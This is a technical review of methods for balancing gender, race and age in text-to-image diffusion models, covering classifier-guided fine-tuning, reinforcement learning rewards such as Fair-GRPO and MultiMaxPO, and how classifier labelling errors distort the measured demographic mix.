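Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts of the form "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". They used 1,000 occupations for training and 50 others, such as senator, fence erector and cardiologist, for testing. In the main experiments they changed only the text encoder, the network that converts a prompt into numbers for the denoising network. They did this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

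For race, they started from the FairFace labels, counting eight but naming seven. Because their classifiers confused some of these labels, they merged the set into four groups: White, Middle Eastern and Latino; East and Southeast Asian; Black; and Indian. The target was an equal share for each group, so a generator could meet it without producing any Latino or Middle Eastern faces.

The researchers trained separate classifiers to judge the results. For each test occupation, they calculated

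bias = (Σ_{i<j} |f_i − f_j|) / (K(K − 1)/2)

where K is the number of groups and f_i is the share of pictures in group i. The formula averages the difference in share over all pairs of groups. For gender there is only one pair, so the bias is simply the gap between the shares of men and women, and it can reach 1. With four racial groups it can't exceed 0.5, and with eight combinations of gender and race it can't exceed 0.25. The original generator's race bias of 0.42 was therefore closer to its maximum than the gender bias of 0.67.

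| Generator | Gender bias | Race bias | Bias across gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Trained on gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Trained on race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Trained on both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

In the original generator, the more common gender made up about 84% of the pictures for an average occupation. Training on gender alone reduced this to about 62%, and joint training to 58%. None of the four earlier methods in the comparison trained against a classifier in this way, and the strongest of them left gender bias at 0.47.

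Some of the remaining bias is due to chance. The researchers scored 60 pictures per occupation for gender and 80 for race. In samples of that size, even a perfectly balanced generator would have an average bias score of about 0.10 for gender and 0.06 for race, so the jointly trained generator's 0.09 for race is close to the best expected score.

Balancing one attribute did not balance the others. Training on race alone left gender bias at 0.74, no better than before, and training on gender alone did not reduce racial bias. Training on gender and race together also reduced the share of old people from 20% to 15%, until the researchers added a target for age. A developer therefore has to specify in advance every attribute that matters.

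Joint training gave lower gender bias than training on gender alone, but this doesn't show that including race helped, because the joint run also used a different classifier, larger batches, a lower confidence threshold and more training rounds.

#### How much of the generator needs to change

Shen and colleagues also tried leaving the generator unchanged and training only five soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that act like extra words in front of every prompt. This lowered gender bias to 0.24, almost as far as training the text encoder (0.23) or the denoising network (0.22) did. Training both together lowered it to 0.17. However, training the denoising network could spoil skin texture and made the generator better at misleading the classifier, so they recommend training the text encoder or the soft tokens.

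#### Other prompts and side effects

The improvement carried over only partly to prompts in a different form. On 40 captions such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the jointly trained generator still had a gender bias of 0.32, and race bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. For "portrait of a flamenco dancer", gender bias fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Given a prompt for a painting of a woman, the generator correctly kept producing women. It showed more Asian women than before, but not more Black or Indian women. Results were better for pictures of two people in a given occupation, where race bias fell from 0.45 to 0.14.

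Training on more kinds of prompts reduced bias more widely. When the researchers added prompts about 250 sports, race bias on held-out sports fell from 0.38 to 0.11 and gender bias from 0.56 to 0.37. This broader training also seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features.

The pictures matched their prompts as well as before, according to CLIP. The lead author also compared pictures for 19 prompts written by real users and found that those from the trained generator were sometimes less smooth or natural. The trained generator also seemed to draw the rapper Snoop Dogg less accurately. One person looking at so few pictures can find such problems but can't tell how common they are.

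In a later comparison, *Debias Anything* (2026) also found that the method worked better for some attributes than for others. The method's discrepancy from the intended mix was 0.050 for gender, 0.198 for race and 0.746 for age, where lower is better.

None of these figures shows whether a generator is balanced enough to release. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* that Shen and colleagues train toward a target but set no pass/fail cutoff. A developer might accept a 58/42 split for one use and reject it for another.

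### Later gradient-based methods

The closest successor, *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025), keeps the adjusted gradient and the content loss but changes the objective. It compares the generated pictures with a reference collection, which was FairFace in the main experiments. For a given set of attributes, such as gender, age and race, the measure adds up the gaps between the generated and reference shares across all combinations. If the developer limits how many attributes to combine, the measure uses the set with the largest total gap. It ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 2.

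A generator trained against the largest gap may improve on gender, then lose that progress when race has the largest gap and training shifts to race. Jung and colleagues prevent this by storing recent pictures and comparisons and including both in each update. The stored pictures also let them estimate the mix while generating only eight new pictures per round.

Jung and colleagues' method reduced the combined gap for gender, age and race from 1.89 to 0.25 on a handful of occupations, including chef and nurse. The best competing method reached 0.44. They did not compare their method with Shen and colleagues' generator, so the results don't show which of the two objectives works better. Jung and colleagues apparently measured the result with the same kind of classifier that guided the training, which makes the improvement less certain.

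*LightFair* (2025) trains the text encoder without a classifier. It first generates pictures for prompts such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" and averages the CLIP embeddings of each group. It then trains the encoder until its embedding of "doctor" is equally far from both averages. Because this loss doesn't depend on a newly generated picture, the gradient doesn't have to pass through the long chain of denoising steps.

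On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LightFair reports a race bias of 0.18, compared with 0.20 for the method of Shen and colleagues. This difference is smaller than the variation between repeated tests, so LightFair's clearer advantage is its lighter training burden, which the paper puts at a quarter of the usual level.

Another approach applies the gradient during generation. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, assign each picture a target category in advance. Partway through generation, their program estimates the finished picture and scores the estimate with CLIP. It then uses the gradient to adjust the numbers that represent the prompt, leaving the generator's weights unchanged, and repeats this over several steps.

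The method reduced gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.85 to 0.26 across six occupations. Kim and colleagues evaluated the images with FairFace rather than CLIP, which the method itself uses. The method avoids a long training run but requires extra computation for every new image.

*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses gradients during generation, but without demographic labels. It aims for equal shares of clusters that an algorithm finds in the pictures, and those clusters need not correspond to race or gender. In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the generator itself through CLIP's scores, but mainly to remove associations that an attacker has planted.

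Researchers have found better ways to handle the exploding gradient in newer and larger generators. These models also pose a memory problem, because an exact gradient requires storing the network's intermediate results for every step. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, first generate the picture without calculating gradients and save the state at each step. They then recalculate only a few steps with gradients and treat the others as fixed. One of their variants cuts all the links between steps, much as Shen and colleagues did, and the other two keep a single link, so the factors can't multiply over many steps.

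All three variants outperformed earlier gradient methods on most measures of picture quality and human preference in tests with models including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. Wang and colleagues did not train for a demographic mix. Their technique could make the alignment loss practical on these generators, but it would not make the classifier's labels more accurate.

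## Training a generator by reinforcement learning on classifier scores

Reinforcement learning needs only the classifier's output, while gradient methods need access to its internal calculations and have to pass gradients back through the denoising steps. The generator makes pictures, a program scores them, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can depend on something with no useful gradient, such as how many of twenty faces a classifier labelled "woman".

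### Denoising as a series of actions

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action. At each step, the model takes the prompt, the step number and the half-finished picture, and produces a slightly less noisy picture. The reward depends only on the finished picture. One of the rewards tested was the size of the compressed image file, which people can't control through a prompt because captions rarely mention it.

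The method relies on chance at each step. The network predicts the next picture, and the program adds a little random noise to the prediction. The outcomes follow a bell curve around the prediction, so the program can calculate exactly how probable the actual outcome was and how a change in the weights would alter that probability. The update is

∇J = E[ r(x_0) · Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

J is the average reward, r(x_0) is the reward for the finished picture, c is the prompt, and p is the probability of moving from one half-finished picture to the next. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the generator's weights, and E is the average over many pictures. The higher a picture's reward, the more the update raises the probability of every step that led to it.

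The formula doesn't use the gradient of r, so any program that returns a number can supply the reward. Gradients also don't pass from one step to the next, because each step treats the half-finished picture as fixed. This avoids the repeated multiplication that made the exact gradient explode for Shen and colleagues.

A reward carries less information than a gradient. It shows that one picture scored higher than another, but not which details of the face or which denoising steps made the difference. Training can also reinforce only what the generator already produces. Onoda and colleagues point out that it can make a rare category more common but can't create one that never appears.

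*Diminishing Stereotype Bias in Image Generation Model using Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, a student project by Chen and Foussereau at the University of California, Berkeley, was an early attempt to balance gender in this way. They trained Stable Diffusion on a gender classifier's scores, one prompt at a time. When they rewarded the "woman" score, all the generated electrical engineers were women after eight training steps. When they instead rewarded gender balance across the whole batch, eight of 16 generated mechanical engineers were women.

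### Comparing pictures made from the same prompt

Generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev normally use chance only once, to draw the starting noise. Every later step is fixed, so there are no alternative actions to compare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, put chance back into each step:

x_next = x_t − h · [v + (σ_t² / 2t) · (x_t + (1 − t) · v)] + σ_t · √h · ε

Here v is the network's estimate of the direction from image to noise, h is the step size, ε is fresh random noise, and σ_t sets how much of that noise the program adds. When σ_t is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary step, x_t − h · v. The extra term in the brackets offsets the added noise, so in theory the generator still produces the same range of pictures in the same proportions.

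When Liu and colleagues added very little noise, the pictures varied too little and training was slow, but too much noise ruined the pictures and reduced the reward to zero. They also made training more than four times faster by generating the training pictures in 10 steps instead of 40. The finished generator still uses all 40 steps.

Their update rule is GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which researchers had already used to train language models. The generator makes a group of pictures from one prompt, and the program compares each picture's reward R_i with the others:

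A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

A_i is called the advantage. If four pictures receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first picture's steps more probable and the last picture's steps less probable. If all four pictures receive the same reward, these probabilities don't change.

The full objective averages the following expression over all pictures and steps:

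min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D_KL

The ratio ρ is the step's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the program generated the picture. The clip function keeps this ratio within a narrow range (ε here is a small number, not noise), so one group of pictures can't change the generator too much.

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator has drifted from the original. For each step, it equals the squared distance between the two generators' predictions, divided by twice the variance of the added noise. The weight β sets how heavily the objective penalises this drift.

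Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with and without the penalty, to draw the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% either way, but a separate picture-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. When they rewarded pictures that people were likely to prefer, leaving out the penalty did not reduce quality, but different starting noises produced nearly identical pictures. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) also credits the penalty with limiting the loss of abilities the generator had before training.

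### Rewarding scarce categories by counting

Chen and colleagues call their version of this training Fair-GRPO. For each prompt, the generator makes N pictures and their SpaFreq classifier counts the number N_k in each category k. A picture in category k then earns

r(k) = ln((N − N_k) / N_k)

A tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero. In a group of 20 pictures with 17 men and three women, each picture of a woman receives a reward of ln(17/3), or about 1.73, and each picture of a man receives ln(3/17), or about −1.73. With 12 men and eight women, the rewards shrink to 0.41 and −0.41. With ten of each, the rewards are zero.

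With five race categories, the formula needs a correction, because every picture would earn ln(16/4), or 1.39, even if the group were perfectly balanced with four pictures in each category. The program subtracts the average over the categories, then limits the result to between −5 and 5. To target shares that aren't equal, a developer can replace the numerator with the desired number of pictures in the category.

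The total reward is the sum of separate results for gender, age and race, so a generator that made every woman young and every man old could still earn the best possible score if each attribute was balanced overall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work reward combinations of attributes.

#### What the index shows and hides

Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 10,000 prompts that did not specify what kind of person to show, with 20 pictures per prompt in each group. They measured the result with their own index, the Multi-attribute, Group-wise Bias Index. It starts from normalised entropy:

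h = −Σ_k p_k · ln(p_k) / ln(K)

K is the number of categories and p_k is the share of pictures in category k. The entropy is 1 when all shares are equal and 0 when all pictures fall in one category. For each kind of prompt, the researchers take the geometric mean of the entropies for gender, age and race, which falls sharply if any one of them is low.

The index combines two such scores, again with a geometric mean. The first comes from neutral prompts. The second comes from prompts that each contain one of nine adjectives, such as "intelligent" or "poor". It is the 10th percentile of the nine results, so it reflects the adjectives with the least diverse pictures.

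Training raised the index from 0.521 to 0.677. Rewarding only gender raised it to 0.630, rewarding only race to 0.591, and rewarding only age to 0.581. Ordinary fine-tuning on the researchers' face dataset, without reinforcement learning, reached 0.619, but the images matched their prompts less well and scored lower for aesthetic quality. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fair-GRPO raised the index from 0.655 to 0.788. Both the rewards and the final measurements came from SpaFreq.

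On neutral prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the gender split went from about 57/43 to almost exactly even. Results for the adjectives were mixed. The table shows the share of the more common gender, calculated from the reported gender entropies, but which gender that was can't be determined from entropy.

| Adjective in the prompt | More common gender, before | More common gender, after |
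|---|---|---|
| aggressive | 99.5% | 91% |
| intelligent | 97.5% | 91% |
| successful | 92% | 94.5% |
| compassionate | 87.5% | 78.5% |
| poor | 85% | 73% |
| unprofessional | 79% | 75.5% |
| professional | 73% | 79% |
| gentle | 72% | 63% |
| trustworthy | 57% | 63.5% |

Racial balance improved for all nine adjectives. Gender balance worsened for "successful", "professional" and "trustworthy", and age balance worsened for five adjectives, including "successful" and "professional".

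The index rose anyway because "aggressive" and "intelligent" had the lowest combined scores before training, and both improved a great deal. A developer who looked only at the index would miss that the combined score for "successful" fell from 0.53 to 0.46, the lowest of the nine.

Picture quality seems to have changed little. The pictures matched their prompts slightly better according to CLIP, and the aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.76. Chen and colleagues also report a better Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones. But the real pictures came mostly from FairFace and a similar dataset, so a wider range of people could improve this score even if the individual pictures looked no more realistic.

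### Rewarding the best example of each category

Onoda and colleagues replace counting with a measure of coverage. Their method, MultiMaxPO, asks how well a set of k pictures represents each category:

G_k = Σ_d w_d · max_i r_d(x_i)

Here r_d(x_i) is the classifier's score for picture i in category d, and w_d is the category's weight, which was 1 in all the image experiments. The program takes the highest score in each category and adds them up. Once a set contains one face that scores high as White, another adds almost nothing to the total, but the first face that scores high as Black adds a lot.

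The order of the two operations is essential, because adding up each picture's scores first would give every picture the same total.

#### Why rare categories gain more

The effect is easiest to calculate if each picture belongs to exactly one category. If the generator produces category d with probability q_d, the chance that all k pictures miss it is (1 − q_d)^k. With equal weights, the expected coverage is

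E[G_k] = Σ_d [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

A small increase in q_d raises its term in the sum at the rate

k · (1 − q_d)^(k−1)

FairFace labelled 3.4% of the faces generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as Black and 56.6% as White. With sets of five, expected coverage rises with a category's probability at a rate of 5 · 0.966⁴, or about 4.35, for the Black category and 5 · 0.434⁴, or about 0.18, for the White one. Moving a little probability from White to Black would therefore add about 24 times as much expected coverage as it removes. The rates are equal only when all the categories have the same probability, which is why equal shares give the highest expected coverage.

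With sets of one, the rate is 1 for every category, however rare. Moving probability from one category to another gains exactly as much as it loses, so there is no push toward balance. For any larger set, the optimum is equal shares, but the size affects how easily training gets there. A set of three, for example, can't contain all five categories. Onoda and colleagues set the set size, k, to the number of categories, the smallest size that can include them all. In a comparison of set sizes from 1 to 13, the FairFace score was highest at five.

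Unequal weights can move the optimum away from equal shares, but the weights needed for a given split depend on the set size. For 75% young and 25% old faces, the formula requires a weight for "young" that is three times the weight for "old" with sets of two, and 81 times with sets of five. Fair-GRPO's reward lets the developer enter the desired share directly.

#### Giving credit to individual pictures

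Training still needs an advantage for each picture. In the simplest version, a picture's credit in a category is the amount by which the set's best score would fall without it. Suppose five faces have "Black" scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.25 and 0.05. The fourth face gets a credit of 0.20, the difference between its score and the next highest, even if the classifier's top label for it is White. The other four get zero in that category.

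A method that counts labels would give no reward here, because no face in the group is labeled Black. Onoda and colleagues see this as one reason counting works less well in their tests. Their method can reward a small move toward a missing category before the classifier assigns any face to that category.

In the main experiments, the generator makes 16 pictures per prompt. For each picture and category, the program averages the picture's lead over every possible set of four others, then subtracts a baseline calculated from the other pictures. The result is the picture's credit for that category, which can be negative if the picture repeats what the group already has. The program rescales the credits within each category before adding them up, so that categories with larger score differences don't dominate. The rest of the training follows Flow-GRPO.

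To test the principle without a classifier that judges people, Onoda and colleagues trained the generator to cover seven colour categories, which a program calculated directly from the pixels. Average coverage in batches of 12 pictures rose from 0.236 before training to 0.370 after. With sets of one, it fell slightly to 0.227.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

For their main experiments, Onoda and colleagues trained the generator on 1,080 variations of "a photo of the face of a person" with different styles, settings and expressions. They tested the trained and original generators on the same 200 occupations, none of which had appeared in training. One training run took about 19 to 23 processor-hours on H100 chips. Shen and colleagues' main runs took about 384 processor-hours, though on an older chip and with a different generator.

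The table gives the Fairness Score for race as measured by CLIP, which supplied the reward, and by the two held-out evaluators. All scores except the original generator's are averages over three training runs.

| Generator | CLIP | Qwen vision-language model | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
| Each picture scored separately | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 |
| Count-based reward | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
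| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |

MultiMaxPO improved the score under all three evaluators and beat both other reinforcement learning methods. It also raised the FairFace score from 0.530 to 0.746 for ten combinations of race and gender.

The count-based row is Onoda and colleagues' adaptation of Fair-GRPO, trained on CLIP's labels, so it doesn't test Chen and colleagues' complete system. The adaptation also works poorly when several categories are empty. Suppose CLIP labels a group as 13 White faces, two Latino and one Asian. The two missing categories have huge potential rewards that no picture in the group can receive, and these inflate the average that the formula subtracts. After the cut-off at −5, the White and Latino faces receive the same reward, although Latino faces are scarce. This is probably not the main problem, because a variant that added up probabilities instead of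 counting labels has no empty categories and scored no better.

#### What remains unbalanced

The groups still differ widely in size at the Fairness Score of 0.771. In the run that Onoda and colleagues break down by group, FairFace labelled 31.0% of the faces Latino, 27.2% White, 19.1% Asian, 14.3% Indian and 8.4% Black. The share labelled Black had more than doubled from 3.4%, but was still less than half the 20% that an equal mix would require.

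Users would also see less variety in a single batch of pictures than the overall score suggests. After training, all five categories appeared in only 19% of 16-picture batches, up from 9% before. A generator that produced each category with equal probability would reach 86%. The average number of categories per batch rose from 3.3 to 3.7.

If every occupation had the same uneven mix that FairFace measured overall after training, about 65% of batches would contain all five categories. The actual share is far lower, so the mix must still differ widely between occupations, with some producing mostly one group and others mostly another. Part of the improvement in the Fairness Score comes from these differences cancelling out across occupations. The count-based method achieved almost the same batch coverage, 17%, despite its much lower Fairness Score.

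The gains also depend on the prompt's wording. With "a professional headshot of a" followed by the occupation, MultiMaxPO raised the FairFace score only from 0.332 to 0.448. Across three alternative wordings, it outscored the count-based method by 0.06 to 0.08, compared with 0.21 in the main test.

When Onoda and colleagues trained on gender alone, there was little to gain because the original generator was already nearly balanced, with a score of 0.986 based on CLIP's classifications. MultiMaxPO lowered the score slightly to 0.935, while the count-based method made the generator clearly less balanced, with a score of 0.746.

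#### Effects on picture quality

MultiMaxPO did not lower any of the three quality scores Onoda and colleagues used. PickScore, which predicts which picture people would prefer, rose from 0.784 to 0.793. The strongest training-free method they tested came fairly close to MultiMaxPO on racial balance, with a FairFace score of 0.738, but its pictures matched their prompts much less well. On 80 prompts that did not mention people, MultiMaxPO did not make the generator add more people.

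The penalty for drifting from the original generator made little difference here. Without it, the Fairness Scores were slightly higher and PickScore was the same. This result differs from Liu and colleagues' experience, but it comes from a single run, and longer training without the penalty might have done more damage.

The quality scores also have demographic biases. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted the starting noise of existing generators to raise such scores. After the adjustment, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as White, whether the score being raised was ImageReward or HPS, two other models of human preference. CLIP also generally ranked photos of Black people below photos of other groups. When training changes who appears in the pictures, a stable score is therefore weaker evidence that quality is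 unchanged, because the change in people can affect the score and hide a change in quality.

### When training prompts and test prompts differ

Onoda and colleagues repeated the experiments on FLUX.1-dev. MultiMaxPO raised the FairFace score for race from 0.387 to 0.581, a smaller gain than on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each update used 32 pictures instead of 256, which may explain part of the difference.

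Training to balance gender did not carry over to the test prompts. Before training, FLUX.1-dev produced 91% women on a sample of the training prompts, which mentioned no occupation, but 65% men on the test occupations. Training therefore pushed the generator toward men, when balancing the test images required more women.

MultiMaxPO made the images generated from the training prompts more varied. In one run, the share of prompts that yielded both men and women in a batch of 16 rose from 48% to 62%. But on the test occupations, MultiMaxPO left the share of men at 65%, and the count-based method raised it to 71%. Classifier error can't explain the failure, because CLIP and FairFace almost always assign the same gender to this generator's faces.

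The researchers then trained on prompts about 200 other occupations. This raised the FairFace score for gender on the test occupations from 0.705 to 0.795, which corresponds to a split of about 60 to 40. The count-based method reached only 0.762, but it produced both genders for the same occupation in 61% of prompts, compared with 56% for MultiMaxPO.

A similar mismatch could explain why Fair-GRPO made images for "successful" and "professional" less balanced, since Chen and colleagues also trained on neutral prompts. They don't report which gender was more common for each adjective, so their results can't confirm this explanation. A developer can reduce the risk by measuring skew on the kinds of prompts users will write and including them in training, because balance on "a person" is weak evidence of balance on "an engineer" or "a nurse".

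## How labelling errors distort the resulting mix

A generator can reach its target according to the classifier and still miss it according to viewers. Here, a category's "true share" means the share of faces that most viewers would place in it. If the classifier mislabels some groups more often than others, training shifts the true shares to compensate for those errors.

### Two categories

Suppose a generator produces faces from group A with probability p and from group B otherwise. The classifier recognises A with accuracy a and B with accuracy b. It counts a face as A when it labels an A face correctly or a B face wrongly, so the measured share of A is

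m = a · p + (1 − b) · (1 − p)

Solving for the true share gives

p = (m − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

If a classifier correctly labels 95% of A faces (a = 0.95) and 75% of B faces (b = 0.75), its average accuracy is 85%. When the generator is balanced, the classifier labels 60% of the faces as A, so training for an even split reduces the share of A. Training stops when the measured share of A, m, reaches 0.5. At that point the true share, p, is 0.25 / 0.70, or about 0.36. The developer sees a 50/50 split, but training has moved the true split from 50/50 to 36/64.

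This distortion comes from the gap between the two accuracies. If both were 85%, the errors would cancel at an even split, but not at other targets, such as the 75% young faces that Shen and colleagues aimed for in one experiment. With 85% accuracy for both age groups, a measured 75% would mean a true share of about 86%.

The distortion is usually small for gender. Kärkkäinen and Joo's network recognised 95% of women and 96% of men, so a mix it measured as half women would actually be 50.5% women. The distortion can be much larger for race, because accuracy varies far more between racial groups.

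Classification errors also hide extreme skews. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.75, a generator that never produced an A face would still seem to produce 25% A faces. *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo and Cheung, 2021) calls this a "pinching effect", in which completely skewed generators look less skewed and perfectly fair ones look less fair as accuracy falls.

Even so, labelling errors can't plausibly explain the largest skews. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of faces generated with different emotions, argues that FairFace would have to mislabel a large proportion of non-White faces as White to produce its result. Balestri's audit measured 96% White faces. If the generator had really produced 60%, then by the formula, the classifier would have to have called at least 90% of the other faces White. Errors matter more after training, when the remaining gap may be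 no larger than the distortion they cause.

### Several categories

With more than two categories, the calculation needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to members of each category. If C_ij is the probability that a face from category j gets label i, then

m_i = Σ_j C_ij · p_j

The CLIP classifier that Onoda and colleagues used as their reward labelled 42.4% of White test faces Latino. Suppose that this was its only error. The measured shares would then be

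measured White = 0.576 · White

measured Latino = Latino + 0.424 · White

For CLIP to put 20% of faces in each of the five categories, the true White share would have to be 0.20 / 0.576, or about 35%. Mislabelled White faces would make up 14.7 percentage points of the 20% labelled Latino, leaving a true Latino share of about 5%. The other three groups would stay at 20%. This generator would have a Fairness Score of 1 using CLIP's labels but 0.82 using perfect labels.

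This is a simplification, because CLIP also gave some White faces other wrong labels and made errors on the other four races. Those errors could strengthen or weaken the effect.

A larger error could make the target impossible to reach. If CLIP labelled more than half of White faces as Latino, no actual mix of faces could give equal counts. Any mix with enough White faces for CLIP to label 20% of all faces White would also have more than 20% labelled Latino, from the mislabelled White faces alone.

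Errors tend to grow with the number of categories. Teo and Cheung sampled photographs in known proportions and classified them by combinations of gender, black hair, smiling and bangs. One of their measures, once rescaled, equals one minus the Fairness Score. Its average error rose from 0.02 with two categories to 0.06 with four, 0.08 with eight and 0.12 with sixteen.

### Checking the prediction against a trained generator

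FairFace's counts before and after MultiMaxPO training allow a rough check of the prediction.

| Category | FairFace, before training | Predicted if CLIP's counts were equal | FairFace, after MultiMaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56.6% | 35% | 27.2% |
| Latino | 23.8% | 5% | 31.0% |
| Asian | 10.4% | 20% | 19.1% |
| Indian | 5.7% | 20% | 14.3% |
| Black | 3.4% | 20% | 8.4% |

The predicted pattern did not appear. Latino faces became the largest group instead of nearly vanishing, and White faces fell below the predicted share.

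One reason is that training never reached the point the prediction describes. CLIP's own Fairness Score was only 0.659 after training, so its counts were still far from equal.

MultiMaxPO also rewards soft scores, whereas the prediction is about label counts. Suppose CLIP gives a White face 0.50 for Latino and 0.45 for White. A label count would include this face as Latino. Under MultiMaxPO, the face earns no credit for Latino if another face in the set scores 0.90 for Latino. The reward therefore favours clear examples of each category, which CLIP may mislabel less often.

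FairFace's errors also affect the comparison, but they probably don't explain most of the difference. FairFace correctly labelled 82.9% of the White validation faces it detected. If it labelled all the others Latino, a generator with the predicted mix would measure about 29% White, close to the 27% actually measured, but only 11% Latino. To reach the measured 31% Latino, FairFace would also have to mislabel many faces from other groups as Latino, including more than half of the Black faces if the predicted Black share of 20% were right.

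CLIP may also make different errors on generated faces than on photographs. If it had mislabelled 42% of the original generator's White faces, it would have counted about 48% of all faces as Latino and 33% as White. Training for balance should then have reduced the Latino share, yet the share measured by FairFace rose by seven points. Settling the question would require a confusion matrix for CLIP on generated faces labelled by people.

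### Correcting the measured shares

Teo and colleagues built such a labelled collection for gender, using faces from Stable Diffusion and from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, two older generators that don't need a written prompt. Four workers labelled each picture, and the majority decided its label. Workers could also mark a picture as unidentifiable, which removed about 3% of the StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin faces and 1% of the Stable Diffusion faces.

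The researchers then compared the classifiers' counts with the workers'. The table gives the share of women in some of their tests and the result of their correction method, CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement).

| Generator or Stable Diffusion prompt | Classifier | Accuracy, women / men | Workers' labels | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18 | 94.7% / 98.3% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
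| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16 | 80.1% / 91.9% | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| "an individual" | CLIP | 99.8% / 97.5% | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| "one person" | CLIP | 99.8% / 97.5% | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| "a person" | CLIP | 99.8% / 97.5% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

The VGG-16 result is the most worrying, because a generator that produced almost two women for every man looked nearly balanced. The other errors sound larger than they are because the paper divides each one by the true share. CLIP's error for "an individual" is 9% by that measure but only 1.7 percentage points. Most of the pictures showed men, so mislabelling 2.5% of the men as women added noticeably to the small count of women.

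CLEAM uses the formula for p given earlier. It takes a and b from labelled photographs, averages the measured share over 30 batches of 400 generated pictures, and solves for the true share. Across two generators, four classifiers and two attributes (gender and black hair), it reduced the average relative error from 8–10% to about 1%. Putting the published accuracies into the formula gives results within one percentage point of the published corrections, a difference too small to change the overall result.

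The researchers also drew photographs in chosen proportions, so they knew the exact mix. For an age attribute that a classifier recognised with about 80% accuracy, a 90/10 split measured as 69/31, while CLEAM estimated it at 90.5/9.5. Standard ways of calibrating a classifier's probabilities helped little, because they mostly adjust its confidence and leave the labels unchanged. In one test, they left average errors of 10% to 15%, compared with 2% for CLEAM.

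CLEAM also gives a corrected 95% interval by applying the same formula to both ends of the uncorrected one. In the 16 main tests on StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, none of the uncorrected intervals contained the true share, while 11 of the corrected ones did. A reliable 95% interval should contain it about 15 times in 16. The corrected intervals are probably too narrow because they account for chance in the generated sample but not for error in the estimates of a and b.

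Teo and colleagues warn that some published fairness improvements are smaller than the measurement errors they found. But an error that affects two generators equally distorts each one's measured share more than the difference between them. When the researchers rechecked an earlier debiasing method, the measured share of the larger gender group had fallen from 72.7% to 68.0%. The corrected shares were 73.8% and 69.0%, so the improvement was almost the same. For black hair, correction made a larger difference, raising the share before debiasing from 72.9% to 80.3%.

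CLEAM requires the classifier's error rates to be the same on generated faces as on photographs, as they largely were in these tests. The classifier also has to do better than chance, because the formula divides by a + b − 1. As that number approaches zero, small sampling errors produce large errors in the estimate. Teo and colleagues give a version for three or more categories that solves the confusion-matrix equations, but their experiments cover only two categories at a time, so CLEAM remains largely untested with race classifiers, where it is needed most.

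*Fairness is in the details* (2025), a later paper on auditing face datasets, adjusts statistical tests for the imprecision of a network's labels. The adjustment affected 88 of 126 results on equal representation and made 84 of them more lenient. In the VGG-16 example, by contrast, correction revealed a larger skew. Allowing for uncertainty makes it harder to rule out balance, while correcting a known error can move the estimate either way.

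Other researchers still count the predicted labels and try to keep the classifier's errors small. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) trains its classifier on labelled images from the same dataset as the generator and says there are "no good alternatives for automatic attribute labeling".

### Why a correction can fail during training

A developer could build the correction into the target. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.75, aiming for a measured 60% would give a true even split if the accuracies stayed the same. But training changes the faces, which can change the accuracies even though the classifier's weights stay fixed. If b fell to 0.65, a measured 60% would mean a true share of 0.25 / 0.60, or about 42%.

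The classifier's accuracy could fall if training produced more ambiguous faces, as Shen and colleagues' broader training seemed to do, or rise if the generator learned to draw more typical members of each category. The generator may also learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, which would increase errors because training rewards them.

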